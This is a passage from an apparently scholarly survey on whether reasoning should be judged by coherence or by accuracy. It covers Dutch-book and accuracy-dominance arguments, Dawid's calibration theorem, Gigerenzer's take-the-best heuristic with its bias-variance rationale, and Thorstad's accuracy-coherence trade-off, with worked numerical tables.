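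To exploit these preferences, Gustafsson gives the person the one-in-three chance of $3 million as a two-stage lottery. They have a two-in-three chance of surviving the first stage, and then a one-in-two chance of the prize. If they survive the first stage, someone will offer them $1 million for certain in place of the second stage. They know they would accept, which would turn their lottery into the two-in-three chance of $1 million that they like less. They therefore pay a fee at the start to prevent the offer, although they could have kept their original lottery for free by turning the offer down.

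This result is easier to resist than the one about cycles. The person has an understandable reason for each preference, and someone who knows they will be tempted may think a small fee to remove the temptation is worth paying. Whether people lose money through incoherent preferences in real life is a separate, empirical question.

### Accuracy dominance

Joyce wanted an argument for coherence that did not involve bets or trades. In 1998 he argued that incoherent credences are defective even for someone who cares only about the truth, because some coherent set of credences is certain to be more accurate.

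If we add the squared gaps rather than averaging them, the person with credences of 0.6 in A and 0.6 in not-A scores 0.16 + 0.36 = 0.52 whether A is true or false. Credences of 0.5 in each score 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.50 either way. Lower scores are better, so the coherent pair is more accurate in both cases. This is called accuracy dominance, and anyone can recognize it here without knowing whether A is true.

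A graph with the credence in A on one axis and the credence in not-A on the other shows why some coherent pair always does better than an incoherent one. The truth is the point (1, 0) if A is true and (0, 1) if A is false, and the coherent pairs lie on the straight line between these points. The score is the squared distance from a person's credences to the truth. The closest point on the line to (0.6, 0.6) is (0.5, 0.5), and the path between them meets the line at a right angle. By Pythagoras's theorem, the squared distance from (0.6, 0.6) to either possible truth is therefore the squared distance to the line, 0.02, plus the squared distance from (0.5, 0.5) to that truth, 0.50. Moving to (0.5, 0.5) lowers the score by 0.02 whether A is true or false.

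With more claims, the coherent sets of credences form a solid shape whose corners are the possible combinations of truth values. Moving credences from outside the shape to its nearest point brings them closer to every corner. The nearest coherent pair to the credences of 0.95 and 0.55 about Linda is 0.75 and 0.75. Moving there improves the score by 0.48 if Linda is a bank teller but not a feminist one, and by 0.08 otherwise.

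De Finetti proved the theorem for squared gaps, and Predd and colleagues extended it to every continuous proper scoring rule by replacing ordinary distance with a more general measure. They assume finitely many claims and a total penalty that is the sum of the penalties for each claim. They also prove the converse, that no other set of credences dominates a coherent one. In *Proper Scoring Rules, Dominated Forecasts, and Coherence*, Schervish, Seidenfeld and Kadane give conditions under which the credences dominated under a strictly proper score are the same ones that de Finetti's betting argument rules out.

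The theorem fails for some other ways of measuring accuracy. If the gaps aren't squared, credences of 0.6 and 0.6 have a total penalty of 1, the same as credences of 0.5 and 0.5. An incoherent set of credences can even dominate a coherent one. Suppose one of three horses must win a race. A coherent person who gives each horse a probability of one third has a penalty of 2/3 + 1/3 + 1/3, or about 1.33, while someone who is certain that none of the horses will win has a penalty of only 1.

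Much of the argument therefore depends on why accuracy should be measured with a proper score. In 2009 Joyce conceded that the conditions he had placed on accuracy measures in 1998 were stronger than necessary and not all well justified. He then started from a weaker condition, that moving every credence closer to the truth must improve the score. This rules out credences above 1, which are always further from the truth than a credence of 1, but it doesn't show that credences in A and not-A should add up to 1. If A is true, moving from (0.6, 0.6) to (0.5, 0.5) makes the credence in A less accurate and the credence in not-A more accurate, so whether the score improves depends on how it weighs the two changes.

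A critic of coherence may not grant that credences of one third in each horse are reasonable. Without that assumption, one can't reject unsquared gaps on the ground that they would lead a reasonable person to abandon those credences. Norton (2017), in *Circularity in the Scoring Rule Vindication of Probabilities*, objects more generally. Norton holds that whether people must use probabilities to represent their degrees of belief is a contingent matter, so any deductive proof that they must has to start from premises at least as strong as that conclusion.

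The theorem may not persuade someone who has no view about how to measure accuracy. It carries more weight with anyone who already judges forecasters by their Brier scores, as many researchers interested in correspondence do. By that measure, every incoherent forecaster could have given different forecasts that were certain to be more accurate, whatever happened.

### How much accuracy coherence guarantees

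The guaranteed improvement can be tiny compared with the improvement that comes from knowledge. The table compares an incoherent pair of credences with two coherent pairs, again using the sum of squared gaps.

| Credence in A | Credence in not-A | Score if A is true | Score if A is false |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0.20 | 0.050 | 1.450 |
| 0.85 | 0.15 | 0.045 | 1.445 |
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.500 | 0.500 |

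As the theorem requires, credences of 0.85 and 0.15 are better than 0.9 and 0.2 whether A is true or false, but only by 0.005. If A is true, the incoherent person is far more accurate than the coherent person who has no idea. The only coherent pairs that do better than 0.9 and 0.2 in both cases have a credence in A between about 0.842 and 0.851.

The theorem compares an incoherent person with a particular alternative version of themselves. It doesn't imply that coherent people are more accurate than incoherent ones, because two people usually also differ in what they know.

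Risberg and Fogal (2025), in *Coherence and Incoherence*, raise a different objection to explanations of incoherence as a guaranteed failure. They argue that such explanations miss the difference between attitudes that support one another and random, unrelated ones.

### Becoming less incoherent

Nobody can make all their credences coherent. Twenty independent yes-or-no claims have more than a million possible combinations of truth values, and people have opinions on far more than twenty. If coherence were worth having only when it was perfect, people would have little reason to pursue it.

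De Bona and Staffel (2017) show in *Graded Incoherence for Accuracy-Firsters* that, for suitable measures of accuracy and incoherence, someone who moves their credences in a straight line towards the nearest coherent set becomes more accurate with every step, even if they never reach it and whatever the facts are. Konek illustrates this with Joshua, who starts with credences of 0.2 in heads and 0.2 in tails. The nearest coherent pair is 0.5 and 0.5. The last column of the table gives the loss that a bookmaker could guarantee, as a share of the total stakes.

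| Credence in heads and in tails | Score, whichever way the coin lands | Guaranteed loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0.20 each | 0.6800 | 30% |
| 0.21 each | 0.6682 | 29% |
| 0.22 each | 0.6568 | 28% |
| 0.49 each | 0.5002 | 1% |
| 0.50 each | 0.5000 | 0% |

The guarantee applies only along that path. Someone with credences of 0.5 in A and 0.55 in not-A is less incoherent than someone with credences of 0.9 and 0.2, but is also less accurate if A is true, with a Brier score of 0.55 rather than 0.05 (lower is better). The result also doesn't settle which reasoning strategies a person should use. Thorstad argues in *The accuracy-coherence tradeoff in cognition* that accuracy and coherence conflict in the choice of strategies.

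Moving to the nearest coherent set of credences may also be a mistake. Suppose Joshua knows that the coin is biased and has only a 20% chance of landing heads. He should then keep his credence of 0.2 in heads and raise his credence in tails to 0.8. These credences don't dominate his present ones, because they score 1.28 if the coin lands heads, much worse than his present 0.68. But they score 0.08 if it lands tails, and their expected score is 0.32, compared with 0.50 for credences of 0.5 and 0.5. Joyce, whom Konek quotes, compares dominance to Churchill in northern Manitoba having better weather than Vostok in Antarctica in every season, which is no reason to recommend Churchill's climate.

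Konek shows that Joshua could even make worse decisions by moving to the nearest coherent pair of credences. Suppose he can choose a safe option, worth 3 if the coin lands heads and 4 if it lands tails, or a risky one, worth −1 if heads and 6 if tails. Given the real chances, the risky option has an expected value of 4.6 and the safe one 3.8. If Joshua relies on his credence of 0.2 in heads, he correctly picks the risky option. If he has raised that credence to 0.5, he picks the safe one, although he is now immune to Dutch books. Konek concludes that immunity to Dutch books is a bad measure of how well credences guide action, though some way of becoming coherent still improves both accuracy and guidance if the measures of the two are similar enough.

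Luck can also affect a person's degree of incoherence. Babic (2021), in *Approximate Coherentism and Luck*, considers incoherent people who revise their credences by Bayes's theorem when they learn something new. Depending on what they happen to observe, they may become more incoherent. Judging people by their degree of coherence therefore doesn't fully avoid the luck that made it seem unfair to judge them by results.

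### Dawid's calibration theorem

A coherent person can be badly wrong, and the statistician Philip Dawid found that such a person also has trouble allowing for this possibility. In *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian* (1982), he considers a forecaster who each day gives a probability of rain for the next day, then sees whether it rains. The forecaster is coherent, so each forecast follows by the rules of probability from their initial beliefs and everything they have seen since.

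Dawid then picks a set of days on which to test the forecasts, such as every day with a forecast close to 30%, or every day that follows a wet one. The only restriction is that each day must be chosen using only information available the day before, since otherwise a tester could choose only the dry days. Dawid proved that a coherent forecaster must assign probability 1 to being well calibrated in the long run, meaning that the proportion of wet days in the set gets ever closer to the average forecast for those days as their number grows without limit.

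The theorem holds because a coherent forecaster expects their next error to be zero on average. If they thought rain was more likely than they had forecast, they would have raised the forecast. From their point of view, the errors are like winnings in a fair game, whose average per round tends towards zero over many rounds.

To see why this bothered Dawid, suppose the forecaster also names a temperature each day that they think the maximum is equally likely to be above or below. By their own beliefs, the results should look like tosses of a fair coin. If the maximum is above the named temperature on 80 of the first 100 days, they had given that less than a one in a billion chance. An observer would conclude that the forecasts are too low. Raising the next one seems sensible, but it already follows from the forecaster's coherent beliefs, which take the whole record into account. Dawid concludes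 that correcting such forecasts in light of their record is incoherent.

Dawid also found the certainty itself unreasonable. A coherent forecaster has to give poor long-run calibration a probability of zero, but no realistic forecaster is sure of being well calibrated. The zero also conflicts with Cromwell's rule, which Dawid found compelling and under which people should not give a probability of zero to anything they regard as a serious possibility. De Finetti's definition of coherence permits it, because the definition rules out only bets that are certain to lose. But Dawid wrote that the result had shaken his confidence that the theory of coherence applies universally.

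He advised treating one's own probabilities like the output of a computer system for medical diagnosis, which doctors use while it seems to work and change or discard when its predictions fail. A forecaster who follows this advice gives up coherence to respond to evidence of inaccuracy.

In a comment published with Dawid's paper, the statistician Joseph Kadane accepted the theorem but thought it less damaging. To be coherent in Dawid's sense, a forecaster would have to state in advance how they would respond to every possible future observation and to scientific theories nobody has thought of yet, which no human could do. Someone who had done it would already have decided how to respond to a run of 80 high temperatures in 100 days, so the run would give them no new reason to change their mind. Kadane also noted that no finite series of results can contradict a claim about an infinite one.

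Kadane's reply works better for an ideal forecaster than for a real one. Real people have not thought through every possible record, so a long run of errors can show them something they overlooked. *The calibration question* suggests that a forecaster may attribute some bad experiences to luck, but must weigh this against the possibility that they know less than they thought. Dawid gave no precise rule for when to abandon one's probabilities, and he admitted that the revised forecasts might be no better calibrated than coherent ones.

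## The case for accuracy in the environment as the standard

Dawid would abandon coherent probabilities only after they had built up a bad record. Gerd Gigerenzer, Ralph Hertwig, Peter Todd, Hal Arkes and other psychologists go further and judge reasoning by its success from the start. They call a decision strategy ecologically rational if it suits the structure of the environment where someone uses it.

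Most of the strategies Todd and Gigerenzer study are heuristics, simple rules that ignore some of the available information. In *Précis of Simple heuristics that make us smart* (2000), they write that "the function of heuristics is not to be coherent". On their view, heuristics exist to help people make reasonable inferences with limited time and knowledge, so researchers should judge them by their accuracy, speed and how little information they need. In *Why Heuristics Work*, Gigerenzer describes this kind of rationality as "defined by correspondence rather than coherence". This is a claim about how to evaluate reasoning, so it could be true even if people seldom used heuristics.

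### What coherence rules leave out

A coherence rule takes no account of what a decision is about, what the person wants or what their surroundings are like. Arkes and colleagues conclude that such a rule can't distinguish good decisions from bad ones by itself. They give four arguments against treating coherence as a universal standard:

1. There is little evidence that incoherence costs people anything, or that people fail to learn when it does.
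2. Well-adapted behaviour can break coherence rules, as when a foraging animal's best choices form a circle or a polite dinner guest declines the last apple but would take one of two.
3. Coherence is often unattainable, because people have too many beliefs to check or goals that conflict.
4. Coherence is valuable in particular environments, where it helps people reach some other goal.

An experiment by Gigerenzer and Hug (1992) illustrates the second argument. Participants read a rule that an employee who works at the weekend gets a day off during the week. They saw four cards, each for a different employee, with weekend work recorded on one side and days off on the other. The visible sides read "worked on the weekend", "did not work on the weekend", "did get a day off" and "did not get a day off". Participants had to pick only the cards that could reveal a violation of the rule.

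The rule is broken only when someone works on the weekend and gets no day off, so the logical choice is the cards "worked on the weekend" and "did not get a day off". Among participants who took the employee's side, 75% chose those two cards. Most who took the employer's side chose "did not work on the weekend" and "did get a day off", a pair that only 2% of the employee group chose. An employer is cheated when someone takes a day off without earning it, so Arkes and colleagues conclude that people were trying to avoid being cheated rather than to follow logic.

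Another explanation is that the "employers" took the rule to mean that only people who work at the weekend get a day off. The two cards they chose are the right ones for testing that rule, so their logic may have been sound. The experiment is good evidence that researchers can misjudge people's reasoning if they ignore people's goals, but weaker evidence that illogical reasoning helps people achieve those goals.

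On the third argument, Arkes and colleagues calculate that someone with 20 beliefs about each of 150 acquaintances would need 4,498,500 comparisons to check every pair of those 3,000 beliefs for consistency. They say the number of comparisons grows exponentially with the number of beliefs, but the growth is quadratic, because n beliefs form n(n − 1)/2 pairs.

Arkes and colleagues illustrate conflicting goals with a doctor in Virginia named Merenstein, who explained the benefits and harms of prostate cancer screening to a patient. The patient declined the test and later died of prostate cancer. His family sued, and the court held Merenstein's residency programme liable for $1 million. Merenstein then began recommending the test to every male patient, although he didn't think the evidence supported it. Arkes and colleagues argue that a doctor in this position can't consistently both avoid lawsuits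 and do what is best for patients. But a doctor with conflicting goals can still have coherent preferences if they settle how much legal risk the doctor will accept for a given benefit to a patient.

In place of coherence tests, Arkes and colleagues propose a research programme with four steps:

1. Identify the goal of the person or group.
2. Identify the strategies they have available.
3. Identify the structure of the environment.
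4. Work out the conditions in which each strategy is likely to reach the goal better than its competitors.

### How take-the-best works

The best-known heuristic from this line of research is take-the-best, a rule for inferring which of two things ranks higher on some quantity, such as which of two cities has more people. Gigerenzer and Goldstein (1996) tested it against more complex methods in *Reasoning the Fast and Frugal Way*.

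The rule uses yes-or-no cues in order of validity. A cue's validity is the share of pairs it gets right among those for which it gives an answer. For example, if in each of 100 pairs exactly one city has a top-division football team, and that city is the larger one in 85 of them, the cue's validity is 85%. The cities and validities in this table are invented.

| Cue | Validity | City A | City B |
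|---|---|---|---|
| National capital | 100% | No | No |
| Top-division football team | 85% | Yes | No |
| Intercity railway station | 75% | No | Yes |
| University | 70% | No | Yes |

A person using take-the-best proceeds as follows:

1. They start with the most valid cue. Neither city is the national capital, so they move on.
2. They check the football cue. City A has a team and City B doesn't, so they stop looking.
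3. They infer that City A is larger.

They never consider the railway station or the university, both of which favour City B. Someone using tallying, which counts the cues on each side equally, would choose City B by two to one. Multiple regression would give each cue its own weight and add up the weighted cues, so its answer would depend on the weights.

Todd and Gigerenzer report a comparison of these methods on 20 data sets, with tasks such as predicting which of two Chicago high schools had the higher dropout rate. The comparison also included Minimalist, a rule that works like take-the-best but picks cues in random order. Each method learned from one part of the data and then made predictions about the rest.

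| Method | Average number of cues used | Correct on the data it learned from | Correct on new data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take-the-best | 2.4 | 75% | 71% |
| Tallying | 7.7 | 73% | 69% |
| Multiple regression | 7.7 | 77% | 68% |
| Minimalist | 2.2 | 69% | 65% |

Take-the-best was the most accurate method on new data, although regression was the most accurate on the data it had learned from. Gigerenzer and Brighton (2009) recall in *Homo Heuristicus* that the experienced decision theorists they asked to guess the result all expected take-the-best to do worse than regression, typically by 5 to 10 percentage points. Its advantage partly reflects the use of yes-or-no cues. Gigerenzer notes that take-the-best and regression were equally accurate when the methods could use the cues' full numerical values.

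Gigerenzer and Goldstein say that rules such as take-the-best violate basic principles of classical rationality because they don't look up and combine all the information. But a rule can ignore information and still be coherent. If the order of cues is fixed and every city's cue values are known, take-the-best ranks cities the way a dictionary orders words. It therefore can't rank A over B, B over C, and C over A, except by guessing between cities with identical cue values.

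Minimalist can produce intransitive rankings because it checks cues in random order. Suppose City A has only a football team, City B only a university and City C only a railway station. If the rule happens to check for a football team first when comparing A and B, a university first for B and C, and a station first for C and A, it ranks A above B, B above C and C above A. Todd and Gigerenzer cite Minimalist as evidence that an intransitive rule can still be fairly accurate, though it was the least accurate of the four methods compared. The comparison shows that ignoring information can improve predictions, but it doesn't show that incoherence can improve them.

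### Why ignoring information can improve predictions

Gigerenzer and Brighton explain the success of simple rules by the trade-off between bias and variance. Suppose a method learns from a random sample of cases and then makes a prediction, p, about a new case. The prediction would have been somewhat different with another sample. Call its average over all possible samples m. The actual outcome, y, is the value that a perfect model would predict, f, plus random noise with a variance of σ². The expected squared error is then:

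E[(y − p)²] = (m − f)² + E[(p − m)²] + σ²

- (m − f)² is the squared bias, which measures how far the method's average prediction is from the perfect one.
- E[(p − m)²] is the variance, which measures how much the prediction changes from sample to sample.
- σ² is noise that no method can predict.

There are no other terms because p − m averages zero over the possible samples, and the noise averages zero and is independent of the sample.

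A method that ignores a useful cue usually has more bias but less variance, because it has less to estimate. Suppose a cue, measured in standard units, has a true weight of 0.2 and is uncorrelated with the other cues, and the noise has a variance of 1. Leaving the cue out adds 0.2² = 0.04 to the average squared error. Estimating its weight from n cases adds no bias but a variance of about 1/n.

| Cases to learn from | Error added by using the cue | Error added by ignoring it |
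|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.10 | 0.04 |
| 25 | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| 100 | 0.01 | 0.04 |

With fewer than 25 cases, it is better to ignore the cue, even though it is relevant and takes no effort to look up. The exact equation applies to squared errors rather than to choices between two cities, but the same tension affects both. Regression estimates a weight for every cue while allowing for their correlations. Take-the-best estimates only the order of the cues, so its answers depend less on the particular sample.

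Gigerenzer gives the example of Harry Markowitz, who won a Nobel Prize for work on how to choose the best mix of assets but divided his own retirement savings equally among the available funds. Equal division estimates nothing from past data, so it has no variance. In a comparison on seven investment problems, none of 12 more complex policies beat it after being fitted to ten years of data. For a choice among 50 assets, the researchers estimated that the complex policies would need about 500 years of data to do better.

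The bias-variance argument is a good reason not to assume that using more information is always better, but it is a weaker argument against coherence, because a coherent reasoner can also accept some bias in exchange for less variance. For example, someone who starts out believing that most cues have small weights, and updates by Bayes's theorem, will not overreact to a small sample. Todd and Gigerenzer themselves say that simple heuristics performed "nearly as well as" sophisticated Bayesian methods. That is impressive for rules that need so little calculation, but it doesn't make them more accurate than the Bayesian methods.

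### When one cue is enough

Take-the-best loses nothing by ignoring cues if the rest of the evidence would not have changed its answer. Researchers have identified three conditions that guarantee this when the alternative is a linear rule, which adds up weighted cues. Şimşek, in *Linear Decision Rule as Aspiration for Simple Decision Heuristics*, defines them as follows:

- **Dominance:** one option is at least as good as the other on every cue and better on at least one.
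- **Cumulative dominance:** one option stays at least as good as the other as the cues are added up in order of importance, and is ahead at some point. For example, six dollar coins, four fifty-cent coins and two ten-cent coins must be worth more than three, five and one of the same coins. The first pile has more dollar coins (6 against 3), more coins worth at least fifty cents (10 against 8) and more coins overall (12 against 9).
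- **Noncompensatory weights:** each yes-or-no cue has more weight than all the less important ones combined, as with weights of 1, 0.5, 0.25 and 0.125. The later cues can't outweigh the first one that differs between the options.

Şimşek looked for these conditions in 51 real data sets from fields including medicine, sport and ecology. According to Arkes and colleagues, the study found that one or more of the conditions held in 90% to 97% of comparisons. They conclude that simple rules are often a reasonable choice.

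Cumulative dominance was more common than noncompensatory weights. When Şimşek converted all the cues to yes-or-no form, cumulative dominance held in an average of 87% of comparisons, counting ties, but only 17% of the linear rules had noncompensatory weights. With the original numerical cues, cumulative dominance held in 58% of comparisons. Even without noncompensatory weights, the first cue that differed usually pointed to the same option as the full linear rule. They agreed at a median rate of 96% with yes-or-no cues and 85% with numerical ones.

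Arkes and colleagues also say that a simple rule is likely to be more accurate than a linear one in these situations. Şimşek's results suggest that the two are about equally accurate. In the median dataset, a rule that used only the first cue that differed between the options was 96% as accurate as the linear rule with numerical cues and almost exactly as accurate with yes-or-no cues. With numerical cues, its relative accuracy ranged from 51% to 111% across the datasets.

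Şimşek's linear rule was a stronger competitor than ordinary regression because it shrank its weights towards zero to reduce variance. The simple rule also took its order of cues from the linear rule, but a person would have to learn a good order some other way.

### Success at what, and in which cases?

Nobody can measure a strategy's success without stating a goal, and people often have several. Todd and Gigerenzer accept this and let researchers weigh accuracy, speed and economy against one another, but they require researchers to state the goal first, which many coherence tests do not.

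Decisions that weigh several goals still require some coherence. Gigerenzer describes a Michigan hospital where doctors sent 90% of patients with suspected heart disease to an overcrowded intensive care unit. Researchers designed a short series of yes-or-no questions that predicted heart attacks better than the doctors or a complex statistical model did. Whether to adopt such a rule also depends on how much worse it is to miss a heart attack than to fill a bed unnecessarily. If the hospital accepts a higher risk of missed heart attacks on Monday than on Tuesday for no reason, it could save fewer lives than a consistent policy would with the same number of beds.

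The result also depends on the reference class, the set of cases used to measure success. Having a football team might be a good sign that a city is large when the cases come from a whole country, but a poor one within a single region. The rule's overall record doesn't show which set is relevant to a particular choice. Gigerenzer answers that people learn from experience and from other people which heuristics suit which situations, and that evolution has also shaped some of these choices. He acknowledges that people adapt less well if the environment changes after a heuristic has become a habit. Todd and Gigerenzer list how to measure accuracy in changing environments among the problems they have yet to solve.

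Even when people agree on the goal and reference class, a rule's good average record doesn't excuse a mistake that the person using it could have corrected. Suppose the person comparing Cities A and B knows that City A is a small town where a billionaire pays for the football team. Take-the-best still picks City A. The person has good reason to think this answer is wrong, even if the rule is right about most pairs of cities.

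Gigerenzer replies that people check whether a heuristic suits the case before they use it. One heuristic is to assume that a city you have heard of is larger than one you haven't. In an experiment at Stanford, participants compared an invented city called Heingjing with Chernobyl, which they knew because of the nuclear accident, and with Sausalito, a nearby town of about 7,500 people. Many set the heuristic aside and said that Heingjing was larger. But Todd and Gigerenzer report another experiment in which participants still followed the heuristic in 92% of their inferences after learning facts suggesting that some of the cities they recognized were small.

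The bias-variance argument suggests another reply, which is that someone who makes too many exceptions will start reacting to noise. This is a good reason to be cautious about exceptions based on uncertain evidence. But it doesn't apply to the Linda problem, where people can spot and correct the mistake without estimating anything from data.

### Do probability rules apply to single events?

Gigerenzer has also questioned whether researchers were right to call answers to the Linda problem errors. On the frequentist view, which he describes as dominant among statisticians, a probability is the frequency of something in a long series of cases. A claim about one person, such as that Linda is a bank teller, therefore has no probability.

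Vranas (2000), in *Gigerenzer's normative critique of Kahneman and Tversky*, answers that people still have degrees of confidence in single events, whether or not frequentists call them probabilities. It is unreasonable, for example, to be highly confident both that Linda is a bank teller and that she isn't. Gigerenzer told Vranas that he did not deny that such judgments have standards. He objected that Kahneman and Tversky had assumed particular standards without justifying them.

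Vranas then tries to justify two of them, starting with calibration. He argues that a patient would have reason to be upset on learning that a surgeon who claims to be 99% confident is right only 75% of the time. Gigerenzer replied that a few reasonable examples can't justify a general norm. Vranas agrees, but thinks the examples are convincing enough that anyone who rejects the norm should explain why. He also concedes that surgery differs from the quiz questions in many calibration experiments, so the example doesn't directly show that overconfidence in those experiments is an error.

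The second standard is that degrees of confidence should obey the probability rules. Vranas cites in its support the Dutch book argument, Joyce's accuracy argument and an argument that derives probabilities from rational preferences. Gigerenzer objects that a norm has to be justified for the particular problem. Vranas replies that these arguments don't depend on the subject matter, so a critic needs to show which step fails.

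Vranas's case is stronger than Gigerenzer's here. A bet on Linda's job works the same way as a bet on a horse, and Gigerenzer doesn't identify a false premise in his reply. But the arguments don't show how serious a violation is, which may well vary with the problem.

Content matters more when someone has to choose the numbers for a calculation. In another of Tversky and Kahneman's problems, 85% of a city's cabs are green and 15% are blue, and a witness says that the cab in a hit-and-run accident was blue. When a court tested the witness with equal numbers of each colour, he was right 80% of the time. If he was as reliable on the night, Bayes's theorem gives a probability of 0.12 / (0.12 + 0.17), or 41%, that the cab was blue.

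But a witness who knows that blue cabs are rare may be less willing to call a cab blue on the street than in a test. If he would correctly identify 60% of blue cabs and mistake only 5% of green ones for blue, the probability that the cab was blue rises to 68%. Gigerenzer and a colleague used the problem to argue that statistics does not always give a single right answer. Vranas replies that the answers differ because they rest on different assumptions about the witness, and that each answer follows from the same rules of probability.

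Gigerenzer also argued that people may neglect base rates because of what the experimenter seems to imply. In one version of the engineers and lawyers problem, participants learned that experts had done the task very accurately and that matching the experts would earn them a bonus. Participants might have inferred that the descriptions were highly informative and that they could ignore the base rates. Vranas considers this an explanation of their answers rather than a justification. It could partly justify them, since it is reasonable to give more weight to evidence that experts apparently found useful. But it would not justify ignoring the base rate for a description with no useful information.

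### Where Arkes and colleagues want coherence

Arkes and colleagues value coherence where it serves a goal, and their main example is equal treatment under the law. A DNA expert can describe a test's accuracy in conditional probabilities, such as the chance that someone who is not the source will match, or in natural frequencies, such as how many of every 100,000 people who are not the source will match. The two descriptions are logically equivalent, but they led to different verdicts in a study of two realistic rape cases. The participants were 27 legal professionals, including judges and law professors, and 127 advanced law students.

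| | Conditional probabilities | Natural frequencies |
|---|---|---|
| Professionals who correctly estimated the probability that the defendant was the source | 13% | 68% |
| Students who did so | 1% | 44% |
| Professionals who found the defendant guilty | 45% | 32% |
| Students who did so | 55% | 33% |

If experts described the evidence differently from trial to trial, a defendant's chance of conviction would depend partly on the expert's choice of words. Arkes and colleagues therefore recommend that courts consistently use one clear description. Consistency alone would not be enough, because a court that always used conditional probabilities would treat defendants equally but often misunderstand the evidence.

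Arkes and colleagues maintain that coherence is never a goal in itself, even for courts. But equal treatment means, in part, deciding similar cases in similar ways, so consistency is part of a court's goal as well as a way to achieve it.

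## The view that limited reasoners must trade one for the other

The philosopher David Thorstad takes a position between these two camps. In *The accuracy-coherence tradeoff in cognition*, he argues that people with limited time, memory and attention often have to give up accuracy to become more coherent. Coherence could still be an ideal for a reasoner without those limits.

Psychologists already accept that more accurate strategies tend to take more effort. Thorstad argues that there is often a similar trade-off between accuracy and coherence, though his claim is about the strategies people use rather than any single judgment. For choices, which have no right answer, the quality of the decision replaces accuracy.

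### Three cars

Suppose someone choosing between cars cares first about price and then about safety. A strict rule would pick the cheaper car and use safety only to break exact ties. Thorstad calls this "quite a silly way to buy a car". A more tolerant rule ignores price differences under $1,000 and safety differences of one star or less.

| | Car A | Car B | Car C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price | $19,000 | $18,600 | $17,800 |
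| Safety rating | 4 stars | 2.5 stars | 1 star |

A buyer who follows the tolerant rule makes these choices:

- **A or B:** the prices differ by only $400, so the buyer picks A, which is safer.
- **B or C:** the prices differ by $800, so the buyer picks B, which is safer.
- **C or A:** the prices differ by $1,200, so the buyer picks C, which is cheaper.

These preferences are circular. Someone who follows the strict rule avoids this by ranking every car by price, but buys a one-star car to save $800.

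Whether the tolerant rule leads to better choices depends on how much the buyer values safety. If each extra star is worth a fixed sum to the buyer, the two rules compare as follows.

| Value of an extra star | Best order | Correct choices, tolerant rule | Correct choices, strict rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | A, B, C | 2 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| $450 | A, C, B | 1 of 3 | 1 of 3 |
| $200 | C, B, A | 1 of 3 | 3 of 3 |

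So the example shows a trade-off only for buyers who care a lot about safety. Those buyers could avoid it by putting a dollar value on each star and adding it up. They would then get all three choices right, and their choices would never go in a circle. This method is easy with two features but much harder with a dozen.

The tolerant rule comes from Tversky's *Intransitivity of Preferences* (1969), which describes a hypothetical employer choosing between job applicants. The employer cares most about intelligence but knows that test scores are unreliable, so when two applicants' IQs are within three points of each other, the employer picks the more experienced one. Tversky doubted that the resulting circular preferences were irrational. A shortcut may approximate a person's real preferences very well and fail only in situations designed to exploit it.

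Car dealers do create such situations. In another of Tversky's examples, a buyer starts with a basic model at $2,089 and adds power steering, a radio and other extras, each at a price that seems negligible. The buyer ends up with a $2,593 car and realises the basic one would have been better.

Tversky also produced circular preferences in the laboratory, with gambles that ranged from a 7-in-24 chance of $5 to an 11-in-24 chance of $4. He picked eight students who had shown signs of such preferences in a first session, and six went on to make circular choices. They tended to take the larger prize when the chances were close and the better chance when the chances were far apart. But the gamble with the better chance always had the higher expected value, so a student who always took the better chance would have been coherent and won more on average. Because Tversky designed the gambles this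 way, they show that the trade-off can be absent, but not how often it is.

### Does ignoring small differences improve accuracy?

Thorstad extends the argument from choices to judgments that have a right answer, such as which of two cities is larger. Take-the-best works like the strict rule, since it decides on the first cue that differs. One modified version ignores small differences. Another keeps a running tally of cues and stops only when one city leads by two or more. Both versions can rank three cities in a circle, with A above B, B above C, and C above A.

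Thorstad acknowledges that the paper does not fully study the second version's accuracy. The paper's evidence for its accuracy is that the rule turns into tallying as the required lead grows, and tallying often does about as well as regression. But in the comparison on 20 data sets described earlier, tallying was slightly less accurate than take-the-best on new cases.

Luan, Schooler and Gigerenzer (2014), in *From Perception to Preference and on to Inference*, tested the first version directly. They varied the threshold below which a rule ignores a difference and measured how often the rule picked the right option. In simulations with two cues, the best threshold depended on how much the second cue could add.

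| Correlation of each cue with the fact | Correlation between the cues | Best threshold, in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 and 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.6 |
| 0.6 and 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.2 |
| 0.9 and 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

Across 746 simulated environments with three cues, the best single threshold for predicting new cases was 0.5 standard deviations. This supports Thorstad's view, because a rule with a threshold above zero can rank A above B, B above C, and C above A.

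The result was different for 39 real data sets, on subjects such as the price of diamonds. When the rule learned from half of each data set, the best single threshold was zero. With that threshold, the rule is strict and can produce circles only by guessing. Choosing a separate threshold for each data set improved average accuracy by only about 0.025 percentage points, and zero did better in 22 of the 39. Luan and colleagues explain that the best cue in real data tends to be much more informative than the others, which mostly repeat the same information.

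In these data sets, people would typically have given up almost no accuracy by using the coherent rule. The trade-off is more likely when a second cue is nearly as good as the first and carries different information. Price and safety may be such cues for some car buyers, but nobody can check a preference against a right answer in the same way.

### Variety and complexity

Thorstad identifies two general causes of the trade-off. The first is the variety of strategies people use. No shortcut works well everywhere, so people do better with several, but two strategies may give conflicting answers to similar problems.

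Thorstad's example is a shopper who compares two cereals carefully, picks Mighty Muesli over Good Granola, and then buys it every week out of habit. The muesli boxes gradually shrink and the price rises. One week the shopper buys muesli even though the granola is ten cents off. The next week, enough time has passed that the shopper compares the cereals again and switches to granola at full price. The only change since the previous week is the end of the discount, which should have made granola less attractive. A shopper who used one simple rule every week, such as always buying the higher-quality cereal, would never reverse in this way but would keep buying what is now the worse product.

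The shopper example is weaker support for the trade-off than the cars are, because it shows only that two choices conflict over time. Thorstad answers the objection that the shopper just changed their mind by saying that the shopper's tastes are the same and that they may have learned nothing new that week. Even so, after the second comparison the shopper can consistently believe that granola is better now and was better last week too. Giving different answers to the same question on different occasions is closer to unreliability than to incoherence.

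The second cause is complexity. People who can use more information or think harder have to decide when to do so. The tolerant car buyer looks at safety only when prices are close, which is why A beats B on safety but loses to C on price. The buyer could avoid circles by considering only price, just as the shopper could avoid reversals by never reconsidering, but both would make some worse choices.

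Thorstad also cites the observation that humans break coherence rules more often than other animals do, and that researchers have mostly found violations in relatively sophisticated species. This fits the argument, but the comparison is uneven because researchers can test people on many more rules. Some tests, such as the Linda problem, can't be given to other animals.

### States and processes

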